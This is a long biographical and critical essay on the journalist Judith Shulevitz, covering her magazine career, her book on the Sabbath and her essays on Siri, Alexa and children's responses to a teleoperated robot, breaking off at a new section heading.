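# Judith Shulevitz: her career as editor and critic, and how she came to write about talking machines

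## Editor and critic, from Lingua Franca to The Atlantic

Judith Shulevitz is an American magazine editor and critic who has written mostly about books, religion and family life. She joined the debate about artificial intelligence with three pieces: an essay on children and Siri (2014), a cover story on Alexa (2018) and a review of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a novel narrated by a robot. She came to talking machines as a reader of novels, with no engineering training. Neither her publisher nor the Boston broadcaster WGBH mentions technology when introducing her. Penguin Random House's *Judith Shulevitz* calls her a literary critic, and WGBH's *Judith Shulevitz* calls her a journalist and cultural critic with a passion for starting magazines.

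Shulevitz had been editing and writing for magazines for more than twenty years when Amazon released the Echo, the best-known smart speaker, in November 2014. A smart speaker is an internet-connected speaker with a voice assistant, which is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. Apple had put a voice assistant, Siri, on the iPhone in October 2011.

### Lingua Franca and New York magazine

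From 1991 to 1994 Shulevitz edited *Lingua Franca*, a small magazine that covered the quarrels and ideas of university life. She shared the job with Margaret Talbot, though some biographical notes call her simply "the editor". In April 1993 the magazine won the National Magazine Award for General Excellence among titles with a circulation under 100,000. Its circulation was 13,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Publishing Plum Goes to Newsweek* (1993), and almost the whole staff attended a reception the day before the ceremony. One of the editors, not yet knowing that the magazine had won, compared it to a surprise Oscar contender.

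In Newswatch's *What We Lost When* (2002), published after *Lingua Franca* closed, a contributor remembered the magazine as "journalistic boot camp". After several rewrites of one article, the editors had a native Spanish speaker check all 6,500 words. The contributor credited the magazine, despite a circulation that never passed 20,000, with doing much to invent a kind of intellectual reporting that *The New York Times* then imitated in a Saturday section. This is an admirer's account and covers the magazine's whole life, including the years after Shulevitz left, but it gives a fair idea of the trade she learned there. Reporters treated scholarship as a subject that outsiders could investigate and argue with, provided they did the work.

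She left *Lingua Franca* in 1994 and then became deputy editor and a columnist at *New York* magazine. By 1996 she was on the founding staff of *Slate*.

### Slate and the quarrel over bad ideas

Microsoft started and funded *Slate*, one of the first online-only magazines, in 1996, with the political journalist Michael Kinsley as editor. The Center for the Humanities' *Judith Shulevitz* records that Shulevitz was the magazine's first culture editor and later its New York editor. She also wrote a column, "Culturebox".

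The column, "Culturebox," was an experiment in how to publish. In *Boxes Within Boxes*, a Slate editor's note from about mid-1998, Kinsley observed that strangers could post instantly in the magazine's reader forum, while paid writers waited from several hours to more than a week for their editors. So he let a few trusted writers post directly too. "Culturebox" went from Shulevitz's laptop to the site two or three times a week, on no fixed schedule. Later biographies call her a daily columnist, which seems to overstate the pace. She was therefore publishing much like a blogger some years before she wrote about blogs. Her subjects ranged widely. *Going Dutch*, a Commonplace essay on Edmund Morris's semi-fictional life of Ronald Reagan, cites her on the liberties that twentieth-century biographers took.

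Her most disputed column, published in January 2000, concerned Kevin MacDonald, an American psychologist who had written three books claiming that Jews pursue a "group evolutionary strategy" at the expense of everyone else, and that antisemitism is a rational response to it. MacDonald had volunteered to testify for the Holocaust denier David Irving, who was suing the historian Deborah Lipstadt for libel. Shulevitz also criticized MacDonald's colleagues. The Human Behavior and Evolution Society, a scholarly association, had elected him its secretary in 1995. In her view, scholars who are open to every idea cannot then ignore the bad ones.

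Tooby and Pinker, two prominent figures in the field, disagreed in *Slate Magazine Dialogue On*. Steven Pinker, a psychologist then at MIT, had talked to Shulevitz for the column and found it balanced in some respects and unfair in others. He wrote that science produces a thousand bad ideas for every good one, so nobody can fight them all, and that fighting one concedes that it deserves attention. He added that the society's journal had never printed MacDonald's theories and that the society had no principled way to remove an elected officer for his opinions. He admitted that he had not read the three books.

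John Tooby, an anthropologist who had helped coin the term "evolutionary psychology", thought the column had done harm. *Slate* invited him to debate Shulevitz by letter, and he began on February 2 in *How To Deal With Fringe Academics* (Tooby, 2000). He argued that a person can denounce a bad idea, refute it or ignore it, and that these options are almost mutually exclusive. In his view, Shulevitz had made an obscure man famous by denouncing MacDonald, and had linked to his website without giving readers an equivalent place to find a critical evaluation. Tooby acknowledged that the Irving trial would have raised MacDonald's profile somewhat anyway.

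Shulevitz's last letter in *How To Deal With Fringe Academics* shows how she argues. She first concedes that Tooby had a point when he accused her of playing down the wartime record of Paul de Man, the literary theorist who had written for a collaborationist Belgian newspaper. She gives the details she had left out but keeps her main claim, that de Man's later criticism is not merely an excuse for his early conduct. She also tells readers that they can't settle the matter from the letters, because she and Tooby have only "staked out our territory and waved some flags around" without making their cases.

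She then turned to Tooby's opposition between truth-seeking and moralizing. If moral judgment gets in the way of science, she asked, may only people with the right doctorate comment on an idea? In that case, she argued, anthropologists would have to keep quiet about de Man, and journalism would stop. She pointed out that Tooby had himself condemned de Man and the philosopher Martin Heidegger on moral grounds without a rigorous argument. She was also careful to limit her own claim. She had called MacDonald's theories ugly and antisemitic but never false, and had said that his scholarship on Jewish subjects, the part she knew something about, was shoddy.

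Her attempt to prove what the society's members had known was weaker. A graduate student had pointed her to a comment by MacDonald in a 1994 issue of a leading journal, to which Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett had also contributed. She looked it up and quoted it to show that the antisemitic theory was in print before the election. Tooby replied that the comment had appeared in the journal's last issue of the year, that such issues routinely arrive months late, and that the members had voted by mail early in 1995. He had read the main article in manuscript, before anyone had written the comments. His argument was stronger on this point, since she had shown only that the evidence existed, not that the voters had seen it. Her answer about expertise holds up much better, and it matters more for what came later, because a critic who writes about voice assistants without being able to build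 one relies on the same argument.

She kept reviewing for *Slate* long after she left its staff. Slate's *Recently by Judith Shulevitz* lists the latest 20 of her 61 pieces, and those 20 ran from 2006 to 2011. Fifteen are about books, and 13 of those are about novels or short stories, by Alice Munro, J. M. Coetzee, Philip Roth and Jonathan Franzen among others. Judging by the titles, none of the 20 is about technology.

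### The Close Reader

From 2001 to 2003 Shulevitz wrote "The Close Reader", a column on the inside back cover of *The New York Times Book Review*, the newspaper's Sunday books supplement. She used it for arguments about how people read and what they want from writers, rather than for the line-by-line criticism its name suggests.

Perlentaucher's *Magazinrundschau* (2002), a German digest of the foreign press, quotes two of her columns from the spring of 2002. One criticized "One Book, One City", a program that encouraged all the residents of a city to read the same book. Its supporters, she wrote, wanted what economists call social capital, the trust that lets people get along well enough to build businesses and other institutions. She thought literature instead needed individual, critical readers who follow their own passions. She preferred Oprah Winfrey's television book club, which at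 least nurtured its members after the television was off. The column is in some tension with her 2010 book, *The Sabbath World*, which defends an institution that depends on people doing the same thing on the same day.

The other column was about the French novelist Michel Houellebecq. She first compared him to Jean-Marie Le Pen, the leader of the French far right, since both disparaged Islam and opposed European union and globalization. She then distinguished the two, arguing that people are entitled to condemn a racist remark Houellebecq makes on television but would be foolish to treat his novels the same way, because "an ethic of sober responsibility" is the last thing anyone should want from a good novelist. Two years earlier, she had similarly judged de Man's conduct without letting that judgment settle the value of his work.

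The column most relevant to her later essays on machines is "At Large in the Blogosphere" (May 5, 2002), which introduced her readers to blogs. She defined them as online news commentary, usually by an ordinary citizen, with many links and full of "non sequiturs and ripostes", a definition that Horn (2002) passed on to a mailing list of linguists in *"At Large in the Blogosphere" in tomorrow's Times*. She treated the new technology as a kind of writing and described its conventions. In her account, blogs expressed opinion and did not break stories or spread rumors, at least not on purpose. She called them "one-person pundit shows" with the stridency that television edits out. She also tested a claim that blogs were a conservative revolt against a liberal press, and after a week of browsing had found as many on the left as on the right.

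Bloggers were mostly scornful of the column, and MetaFilter's *At large in the blogosphere* (2002) preserves their reactions from the day it appeared. One called it "puddle-deep journalism" and suspected that she had looked at only one famous site, the commentator Andrew Sullivan's. Another pointed out that she had mentioned at least one more. A more useful objection was that she had treated political blogs as the whole medium, when many people kept other kinds. That seems right, and a week's browsing could hardly have corrected the mistake. In her defense, one participant noted that the political sites now had far more readers than the older ones, so she had at least described the part of the medium that the public was looking at. She is quick to catch the tone of something new, but the column shows a risk that she may generalize from the examples nearest to hand.

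### The New Republic and the resignations of 2014

Shulevitz wrote and edited for *The New Republic*, the Washington magazine of politics and the arts, from 2011 to 2014. Thrive Global's biographical note, *Judith Shulevitz*, gives her title as science editor, while reports of her departure listed her among the senior editors. She could have been both, since one title refers to her subject and the other to her rank.

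The science title fits some of what she published. In an article on the "grayest generation", she looked at the consequences of having children later in life. According to Fresh Air's *Judith Shulevitz*, she connected the trend with a rise in developmental and neurocognitive disorders, and held that the father's age, as well as the mother's, affects a child's health. She was asking what research findings meant for families, and she would later approach Siri in the same way. She also wrote on subjects unrelated to science. In "The Corporate Mystique", an essay included in a blogger's reading list, Afflictor's *Judith Shulevitz*, she argued that a female chief executive is no replacement for a women's movement.

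Shulevitz left the magazine in a dispute with its owner, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who had bought *The New Republic* in 2012. In December 2014 Hughes and his chief executive, Guy Vidra, formerly of Yahoo, replaced the editor, Franklin Foer. The longtime literary editor, Leon Wieseltier, left as well. Most of the senior staff, including Shulevitz, resigned the next day. Vidra wanted to turn the magazine into a digital media company, with half as many print issues a year and more of the staff in New York. Those who resigned believed that he and Hughes were giving up the long, argumentative journalism the magazine existed to publish. Hughes answered that it had to change to pay its way.

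Her doubts about the technology industry predate this episode. *The New Republic* published her essay on children and Siri that April, eight months before the walkout and well before anyone could buy an Echo.

### The New York Times and The Atlantic

When she spoke at the Calvin Center for Faith and Writing's 2012 festival, the center's *Judith Shulevitz* noted that she was already writing for *The New York Times* alongside her job at *The New Republic*. After the resignations she became a regular contributor to the *Times* opinion pages. Her best-known article there, "In College and Hiding From Scary Ideas" (March 2015), criticized students who wanted universities to shelter them from upsetting speakers. She had made much the same argument to scholars fifteen years earlier, when she told them that they could not look away from a repugnant theory.

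Shulevitz became a contributing writer at *The Atlantic*, the monthly that ran both her cover story on Alexa and her review of Ishiguro's novel. Contributing writers there have no fixed beat, so she could write about smart speakers as well as fiction.

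## The Sabbath World and the case for a shared day of rest

Random House published Shulevitz's first book, *The Sabbath World: Glimpses of a Different Order of Time*, in March 2010, four years before her essay on Siri. The Sabbath is a weekly day of rest, which Jews keep from sundown on Friday until Saturday night and most Christians moved to Sunday. In the book, which is part history and part memoir, Shulevitz argues that societies need fixed times when everyone stops working, and that people can't create them by privately resolving to rest more.

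### From essay to book

She first made the case in "Bring Back the Sabbath", a 2003 essay in *The New York Times Magazine*. In a passage quoted in *Bring Back Shabbat* (rabbijosh, 2006), she is astonished by the Israelite Sabbath's notion "that every single creature has the right to rest", whether rich or poor. Years later, in PBS's *Part 1*, the first half of a documentary on the Sabbath, she called it "a kind of workers' rights idea".

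One reader's use of the essay shows why she thought good intentions were not enough. All Saints Austin's *Bring back the Sabbath* (2010), a church blog post, describes a family just back from Switzerland, where the shops shut at six and children came home for a two-hour lunch. Less than a month after returning to America, where shops kept different hours, the family was gasping for breath, though their characters had not changed.

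*Old-New Sabbath*, a review in the Jewish Review of Books, called the essay mistitled because Shulevitz seemed to want *a* Sabbath, some ritual that would halt ordinary time and could be "religiously disciplined" without being religious. The reviewer asked what anyone would then be bringing back. In the book, which incorporates and expands the essay, Shulevitz answers partly with history and partly with an account of what rules do for the people who follow them.

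### Why rest needs rules

Shulevitz's argument starts with the difference between work that takes as long as the task requires and work timed by a clock. She draws this distinction in *The Power of Sabbath Rest*, an interview on the podcast No Small Endeavor more than ten years after the book. She says nobody can get a small child dressed on the clock. She credits the distinction to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, though it is better known from E. P. Thompson. Clocks let people coordinate production and trade over long distances, and she sees the Sabbath as similarly letting them coordinate time off.

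Stopping is hard, even for people who want to. The book opens with "Sunday sickness", an anxiety on the day of rest that the Hungarian psychoanalyst Sándor Ferenczi claimed to have found in a patient. Shulevitz researched the history of his paper and concluded that the patient had never existed, and that Ferenczi meant Saturday but wrote Sunday because he feared antisemitism. Though the case is no use as clinical evidence, she keeps it as a metaphor for people who are missing something and cannot tell that it is a pause.

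Rules help because they remove the need to decide each time. Shulevitz says that someone who goes to the gym every morning at eight no longer has to decide whether to go, and arranges the rest of the day around it. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and argument, lists 39 kinds of work that Jews may not do on the Sabbath, including baking, plowing and shearing wool. Later rabbis extended the rules about lighting fires to electricity. In a radio interview that Elephant Journal reprinted, Shulevitz explained the principle behind the list as a limit on human mastery: "For one day a week, you let the world be as it is."

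Shulevitz also draws on Judaism to answer the question of what a non-religious person would be obeying. Jewish practice, as she describes it, puts doing ahead of believing, and people come to understand a ritual by performing it. That explains how an unbeliever could keep the day, but it is less clear why one should, unless the day also does some good unrelated to God.

### Why everyone has to stop at once

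The benefit she has in mind is social. In *Remember the Sabbath*, an essay in The Forward from around the time of the book, she points out that the Sabbath makes people stop work for the same 25 hours each week. They then see relatives and neighbors instead of the bosses, customers and staff they see on other days. She thinks relationships in which nobody is using anybody hold a society together, and that people need to be free at the same time to have them.

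Competition is the obstacle to a shared day of rest. Suppose every shopkeeper in a town would like Sunday off. If the others close, a shopkeeper who opens takes their customers, and if the others open, one who closes loses business. Each does better by opening whatever the rest do, so they all work, even though they would all prefer that every shop closed. Shulevitz proposes what she calls, in the podcast, a "mutual, non-compete clause", in which everyone agrees to stop together so that no one loses customers by closing.

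She finds the same reasoning among the Puritans, who objected to Sunday trading because one seller put pressure on the others. They had left England partly to keep a stricter Sabbath. They spent four to six hours of it in church, often in the cold, and their laws allowed them to put violators in the stocks, though she says they seldom did. She takes a lesson in tactics from the emperor Constantine, who laid the Christian day of rest over a day that Romans already set aside for the sun god, which was easier than fighting the custom. In PBS's *Part 2* she describes a "romantic Sabbath", which she traces to Rousseau and Wordsworth, who valued unstructured time for its own sake, without any theology. The book's title comes from a later writer in that tradition, D. H. Lawrence, whose heroine in *The Rainbow* wakes with relief into "the Sunday world".

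This is the strongest part of the book's case because it explains why someone who wants rest and can afford it may still not take it. It applies best to people with rivals, such as shopkeepers and ambitious employees, and less to retired people.

### The hurried seminarians

Shulevitz also claims that having time makes people kinder. She calls this the "social morality of time", a phrase she credits to her husband. Her main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973.

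The experimenters recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary, gave them personality questionnaires, and asked each to prepare a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps an injured man whom others have passed by, and the rest on careers. Each student then walked to another building to give the talk. The experimenters told one group that they were late, a second to go straight over, and a third that they had time to spare. On the way, every student passed an actor slumped in an alley and apparently ill.

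Of 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. The share who helped was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% in the middle group and 10% among those who were late. The personality measures did not predict who would stop. Shulevitz was most interested in the students so intent on their deadline that they hardly noticed the man. She concludes that "if time is compressed, we will be less ethical people."

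The difference is large, but the groups were small and the hurry lasted a few minutes. A late student also had an audience waiting, so some of those who walked past may have been torn between two obligations rather than callous. Her argument depends on a weekly day of rest making people more generous on other days, and the experiment can't show that because it only compared people in a rush with people at leisure on an ordinary day.

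### The Soviet Union without a weekend

Her historical example bears more directly on whether rest must be shared. In 1929 Stalin's government introduced the *nepreryvka*, or "continuous workweek". It cut the week to five days, abolished Saturday and Sunday, and divided workers into five groups, each with its own day off. Workers learned their group from a slip of colored paper. On any day four-fifths of them were at work, and the machines never stopped.

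Shulevitz discusses the Soviet Union's staggered work week in *The Sabbath World* and opens *The Atlantic*'s "Why You Never See Your Friends Anymore" (November 2019) with it. The system gave each worker a color that determined their days off. Managers were supposed to give husbands and wives the same color but rarely did. One worker complained to *Pravda*, the party newspaper, about having a day off while his wife was at the factory, his children were at school and nobody was free to visit. In 1931 Stalin conceded that the government had acted "too hastily", and a common day of rest returned that year, but the seven-day week did not return until 1940.

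This is good evidence that people hate resting alone. It is weaker evidence that the policy failed for that reason, because overworked machines were also breaking down and officials were worried about attendance at political meetings. It is also an awkward example for anyone who wants the state to arrange people's rest, and Shulevitz admits that such experiments gave social engineering a bad name.

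### What she says about phones, email and scheduling software

Shulevitz wrote about electronic devices early in her work on the Sabbath. In The Forward she cited a Kaiser Family Foundation finding that American children aged 8 to 18 spent more than seven and a half hours a day on them, up an hour from five years earlier. She objected that such devices have no closing time, so the boundaries between day and night, or work and rest, dissolve. She suggested that families who did not want to keep all the Sabbath laws might try a weekly "electronic blackout".

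In the podcast interview, she adds that phones have made appointments less firm. Before people carried phones, an appointment was hard to change on the day, so both sides kept it. Now people can renegotiate until the last minute, and a fixed block of time that no one may move seems stranger than it used to. She also says that social media companies design their products to keep people engaged, and that being physically present with someone has a bonding effect that is lost on a screen. But she doubts that many people really take a "digital Sabbath". In PBS's film, she criticizes the unplugging movement because people cannot relax offline while they suspect that a colleague is still answering email.

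In the *Atlantic* article, Shulevitz turns from gadgets to employers. Many companies use algorithms to calculate how many workers they need each hour, a practice called on-demand scheduling. It holds down labor costs but leaves workers without a regular schedule. Shulevitz cites a 2018 review of the retail sector which found that 80% of American hourly workers had fluctuating schedules. Forty percent of hourly employees got no more than seven days' notice of their hours, and 28% got three days or less. Among professionals, the problem is long hours. In a survey of 1,600 managers and professionals by Leslie Perlow of Harvard Business School, 92% said they worked at least 50 hours a week, and most spent another 20 to 25 hours monitoring work.

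People then use software to arrange home life around these hours. Some parents use Slack, an office messaging program, to call their children to dinner. Shulevitz and her friends resort to Doodle, a polling tool, to find a free evening. She sees parents reading email on the sidelines of soccer games. She does not think individuals can fix this by deleting apps, since someone can give up Instagram alone but can't decide alone that the boss's emails will wait.

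Shulevitz uses the example of Boston Consulting Group, where Perlow got teams to guarantee each member one free weeknight, on different nights so that clients could always reach someone. Perlow and the firm judged it a success. Shulevitz argues that the frank talk needed to plan the evenings made people happier, which would mean they benefited from togetherness even though they took their nights off separately. She may be right, but the teams got the free nights and the meetings at the same time, so a skeptic could equally conclude that staggered rest is worth having.

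Shulevitz discussed the subject again in The Ezra Klein Show's *Sabbath and the Art of Rest* (2023), an interview popular enough that the show repeated it in December 2024. One listener, Becker, writes in *Ethics becomes a luxury as the speed of our daily life increases* that she learned from it that nobody can practice Sabbath alone and that it takes preparation. Becker credits the line in her title to Shulevitz, but it comes from Darley and Batson's paper.

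The *Atlantic* article criticizes the way employers use people's time, and discusses software mainly as the means. It never mentions voice assistants, although it appeared a year after her cover story on Alexa. Connecting the Sabbath with Alexa may be reasonable, since voice assistants also do away with pauses and closing times, but it is an inference.

### Reception

*The New Yorker* called the book "swift, penetrating" and described it as an attempt to shatter "the habits of mindless workaholism". In *The New York Times*, the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Goldstein praised its "reassuring double-mindedness toward almost everything except erudition". The *Times* listed it among the notable books of 2010, and it was a finalist for the National Jewish Book Award, according to the Calvin Center. Dauber reported for the Jewish Book Council that it also won the American Library Association's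 Sophie Brody Award.

Christian reviewers also responded warmly. Christianity Today's *How Shall We Then Rest?* (2010) found every chapter "wise and winsome", and The Christian Century valued the book's honesty about religious life. First Things' *Review of The Sabbath World* singled out the gulf between the rabbis' Sabbath, a foretaste of the world to come, and the halfhearted efforts of moderately observant families. Shulevitz knew that gulf well, and told Sara Ivry in 2010 that the book had shocked her family because she was famous for complaining about the Sabbath at home.

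The sharpest criticism Shulevitz recalls came from a reviewer who had grown up Orthodox and left. Shulevitz had written that she envied the Kabbalists of Safed, Jewish mystics whose elaborate Sabbath rituals were meant to change the cosmos. The reviewer, who had lived under strict observance, did not envy them. Shulevitz accepted the point, saying that she had not lived that life.

### Who bears the cost of a common day

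A law that makes everyone rest on one day is hardest on people who already rest on another. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws, or blue laws. Jews and Seventh-day Adventists who shut their businesses on Saturday therefore lost a second day's trade. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who was Jewish, wrote a separate opinion supporting the laws. In Shulevitz's summary, he thought this harm trivial compared with the need to preserve "a cultural asset of importance". She calls his description of Sunday the best possible argument for a secular Sabbath.

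Alan Reinach, a religious-liberty lawyer, disagrees in the same PBS film. He says Sunday laws have always favored the majority's religion and violated the spirit of separating church and state. His objection is hard to answer when it comes to the choice of day. A secular purpose explains why a legislature might want a common day off, but not why that day should be Sunday, except that most people were Christians.

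Shulevitz writes in The Forward that Americans cannot return to the old ways of regulating the Sabbath, such as blue laws. She proposes longer vacations, more family leave, and extra pay for anyone who has to work during hours that a community traditionally keeps free. By 2019 she was also citing laws in Seattle, New York and San Francisco that make employers give notice of schedules or pay a penalty, and "right to disconnect" laws in France and Italy that require employers to negotiate a period when staff need not answer messages.

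These measures are much fairer to minorities than a compulsory Sunday, and they would help shift workers. But relying on them means giving up much of her original claim. A nurse with two weeks' notice of her shifts and extra pay for Sundays can plan her life better, but she is still at the hospital while her friends have lunch. Some people will always have to work so that others can rest, and the history of the Sabbath includes an ugly example. Judy Fentress-Williams, another speaker in the film, notes that American slaveholders kept a Sabbath that depended on the people who worked in their households.

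Bergen County, New Jersey, across the river from New York City, still has a strict Sunday-closing law. Nearly a million people live there, and its malls, which a local official says are some of the most successful in the country, close every Sunday. The official believes that when residents last voted on the law, in the 1980s, they kept it by about twelve to one. The county's experience suggests that a shared day of rest can be popular and that shops can survive it, though the law's popularity doesn't help a shopkeeper who also closes on Saturday and so loses two days of business a week.

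## Her essays on Siri, Alexa and a fictional robot, 2014 to 2021

A year before she wrote about Siri, Shulevitz wrote about loneliness in *The Lethality of Loneliness*, a New Republic cover story from the spring of 2013. She argues that lasting loneliness makes people physically ill and can kill them. She follows the psychoanalyst Frieda Fromm-Reichmann in defining loneliness as a lack of intimacy, so someone with a spouse and plenty of acquaintances can still suffer from it. The psychologist John Cacioppo monitored a group of undergraduates for a week. Those who slept badly and had high levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were the ones who were unhappy about lacking close friends. Shulevitz writes that researchers have "proved" that loneliness can kill, which is too strong for findings like this one, since stress and illness can also make people lonely.

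Near the end, she mentions that people score lower on the standard loneliness questionnaire when they care for a pet or start believing in a supernatural being. This complicates her later essays, because if these can relieve loneliness, a talking machine might too, and she would need another reason to object to one.

### A ten-year-old argues with Siri

Shulevitz's essay on Siri appeared in *The New Republic* in April 2014 under the headline "Siri, You're Messing Up a Generation of Children". It begins with her ten-year-old daughter asking Siri on an iPhone who it is and what life means. Before long the girl is calling it stupid and telling it that it's fired. Friends had told Shulevitz that their children also loved Siri and then hated it. Siri often misunderstood simple requests, and when a child asked whether it loved her, it gave a few evasive answers and then said it was not capable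 of love.

A mother had recently asked Philip Galanes, an advice columnist at *The New York Times*, what to do about a son who called Siri a "stupid idiot". Galanes told her to stop him, because insulting a machine was a "dry run" for insulting people. Shulevitz found this advice clueless. She wrote that children have always yelled at their toys to work through aggression.

She was more interested in why children kept trying to befriend something so limited, and her answer was the voice. A child knows its mother's voice in the womb, and a voice without a body leaves the listener free to imagine the speaker. That is why, she says, Freud had psychoanalysts sit behind their patients. She also argues from evolution that for the roughly 200,000 years humans have been talking, anything that talked back was another human, so the brain never needed to tell human speech from an imitation. People can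 still make the distinction, but it takes effort, and manufactured speech fools them "if only for a moment or two".

The evolutionary account may explain why someone says "thank you" to a phone, but that momentary reaction is much less than a friendship. She needed evidence from children to show that they form more lasting bonds.

### The robot in the closet

At the laboratory of Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington, Shulevitz watched a video of a teenage boy playing a game with a robot called Robovie. A man interrupted the game and ordered Robovie into a closet. Robovie protested, and the boy looked uncomfortable and said he was sorry.

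*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes the full experiment. Ninety children took part, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, with equal numbers of boys and girls. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot with arms, a movable head and wheels. Robovie shook hands, talked about the coral in an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way and complimented the child's shoes, getting the color wrong. More than half of the children did not correct it, and some of them later explained that they had wanted to be polite. After a game of "I Spy", Robovie asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

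In the next round, it was Robovie's turn to guess. A second experimenter came in and told the robot to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore. Robovie said that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess, and that the experimenter had hurt its feelings. As she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of the dark. Another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

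The researchers operated Robovie over a wireless network, partly to give every child the same session and partly because the robot could not have behaved as capably on its own. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought someone at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% of the children disagreed.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
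| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| It would be wrong for aliens to make Robovie their servant | 83% | 77% | 57% | 72% |

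Shulevitz writes that most of the children thought the robot had feelings and that people had treated it unjustly. That is true of the whole group, but most of the 15-year-olds did not think Robovie had feelings or that it was wrong to put it in the closet. The children could also easily tell Robovie from a person. Nearly all of them (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them thought it was fine to put a broom there. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 14% said yes, 48% said no and the rest placed it somewhere in between. Shulevitz quotes one child who called it "half living, half not".

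Shulevitz gives the most weight to the children's answers about ownership. Kahn told her that Robovie was "slave-like" to the children, and she comments that growing up among others whom society defines as almost equal can coarsen a person. Few of the children objected to people owning or selling Robovie, but half of the younger ones wanted it to be paid. She leaves out the questions about aliens. The researchers asked the children to imagine a world with robots but no people, where aliens arrive and put Robovie to work. Most said this would be wrong, and 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell it. So the children may have accepted ownership because they thought people were entitled to own machines, rather than because they thought a robot's treatment didn't matter.

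The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the voice. Robovie had a body, looked at the children and hugged them, and Kahn and colleagues did not test a voice coming from a box. They showed that children will treat a machine that behaves like a person as something between a person and a thing, but not whether a talking phone has the same effect.

### Settling for a performance

Shulevitz's first worry about children befriending machines comes from Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who had studied children and technology for several decades. Turkle noticed that children used to describe their electronic toys as "sort of alive" and later as "alive enough", meaning that the toy would do when a person was not available. She feared that people of all ages were learning to accept "the performance of connection" in place of connection. This differs from the worry that children mistake machines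 for people. A child could know that Siri feels nothing and still settle for it because her parents are at work.

The second worry is about obedience. In his paper, Kahn asks readers to imagine a robot that looks after an eight-year-old every afternoon and does whatever the child tells it to. Shulevitz adds that programming the robot to refuse would not solve the problem, because a good parent knows when to say no and when to say yes, and it's hard to see how anyone could teach a robot that. She ends up fearing that commanding a machine is practice for commanding people, which is close to the advice from Galanes she had dismissed a few paragraphs earlier, that being rude to a machine is practice for being rude to people. The essay would have been stronger if she had distinguished the two, for instance by arguing that an insult to a toy is soon over, while a servant who is there every day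 shapes a child's character.

She finishes with privacy. In 2014 Apple sent every question a child asked Siri to its servers and kept it for two years. It stored the recording with a number for the first six months, then removed the number. Nicole Ozer, who followed technology for the American Civil Liberties Union in Northern California, told Shulevitz that a recording could still be traced to a particular phone. Apple said it did not "knowingly" collect children's personal information. The magazine appended a correction because Shulevitz had described this company-wide policy as specific to Siri and had wrongly said that it left the word "personal" undefined. Her main objection was that "friends don't collect data on friends, wittingly or not."

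### "I'm lonely"

Four years later Shulevitz wrote a much longer article, the November 2018 cover story of *The Atlantic*. It ran online as "Alexa, Should We Trust You?" and in print as "Alexa, How Will You Change Us?". People had installed more than 40 million smart speakers by the end of 2017, and the research firm Canalys expected the total to reach 100 million within a year.

She opens with a story about her Echo Dot, to which she had added a program that played a lullaby and then whispered "Sweet dreams". For a few days, Alexa ended its other exchanges with her the same way. She knew it was a glitch, but part of her wanted to believe that Alexa meant it.

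She then admits that she had more than once told her Google Assistant, set to a cheerful young male voice, that she was lonely. It replied that it wished it had arms so it could hug her, and suggested a joke or some music. She knew this was one of many prepared answers but still found it somewhat comforting. The article describes an early kind of voice assistant. By June 2026, according to the Association for Advancing Automation (2026), Amazon was rolling out Alexa Plus, a version for the era of large language models, which compose their own answers.

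In interviews she gave this confession as her reason for writing the article. In CBS News' *How will digital assistants like Alexa or Siri change us?* she explains that she works at home and caught herself telling the device something she would not tell her husband, who "would take it the wrong way". She was shocked and wanted to know why she had done it. RadioWest's *Alexa, Can We Trust You?* (2019) introduces her with the same story, though in its version she confesses to Alexa instead of Google Assistant. The incident explains why she came back to the subject, but she had been interested in it since at least 2014, when she called children "less inhibited avatars of ourselves".

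### Why people confide in a voice

Her explanation in *The Atlantic* starts with prosody, the tone, rhythm, pitch and other qualities of speech that carry meaning beyond the words. Diana Van Lancker Sidtis, who studied speech at New York University, pointed her to an essay about frogs, whose croaks told other frogs who and where they were. Human voices still carry such information, including the speaker's sex, size and level of stress. Clifford Nass, who studied how people treat computers, argued that the brain treats every feature of an utterance as meaningful. Listeners can't stop doing this when the voice is synthetic. When her Assistant read out the weather, Shulevitz pictured a cute young waiter who was also an actor.

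She adds an argument drawn from Walter Ong, a scholar of oral culture, who wrote that speech comes from inside a person and shows people to one another as persons. A machine that speaks therefore seems to have an inside, even to someone who knows that it doesn't. Much of the rest repeats the essay on Siri, including the mother's voice in the womb and Freud sitting out of sight of his patients. She also cites a 2017 study in *American Psychologist* which found that people recognize each other's feelings better when they talk unseen. The study was about people listening to people, so it offers little evidence of what a listener will feel for a machine.

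Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Southern California, offered her a different explanation. He said that people talking to a machine worry less about the impression they are making, so they reveal more intimate things, and depressed people show more of their sadness. On this account, people confide in a machine because they know it is *not* a person and won't judge them. This conflicts with the argument from prosody, though Shulevitz presents the two as if they agreed. If her brain had fully accepted the Assistant as a young man, she would presumably have been embarrassed. Her own case suggests a way to combine the two explanations, since she wanted something enough like a person to be worth telling but which, as a machine, could not be hurt.

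If people confide in machines because the machines sound human, they will confide more as the voices become more lifelike. But if they do it to avoid being judged, a voice that sounds too human might make them more guarded.

### From assistant to companion

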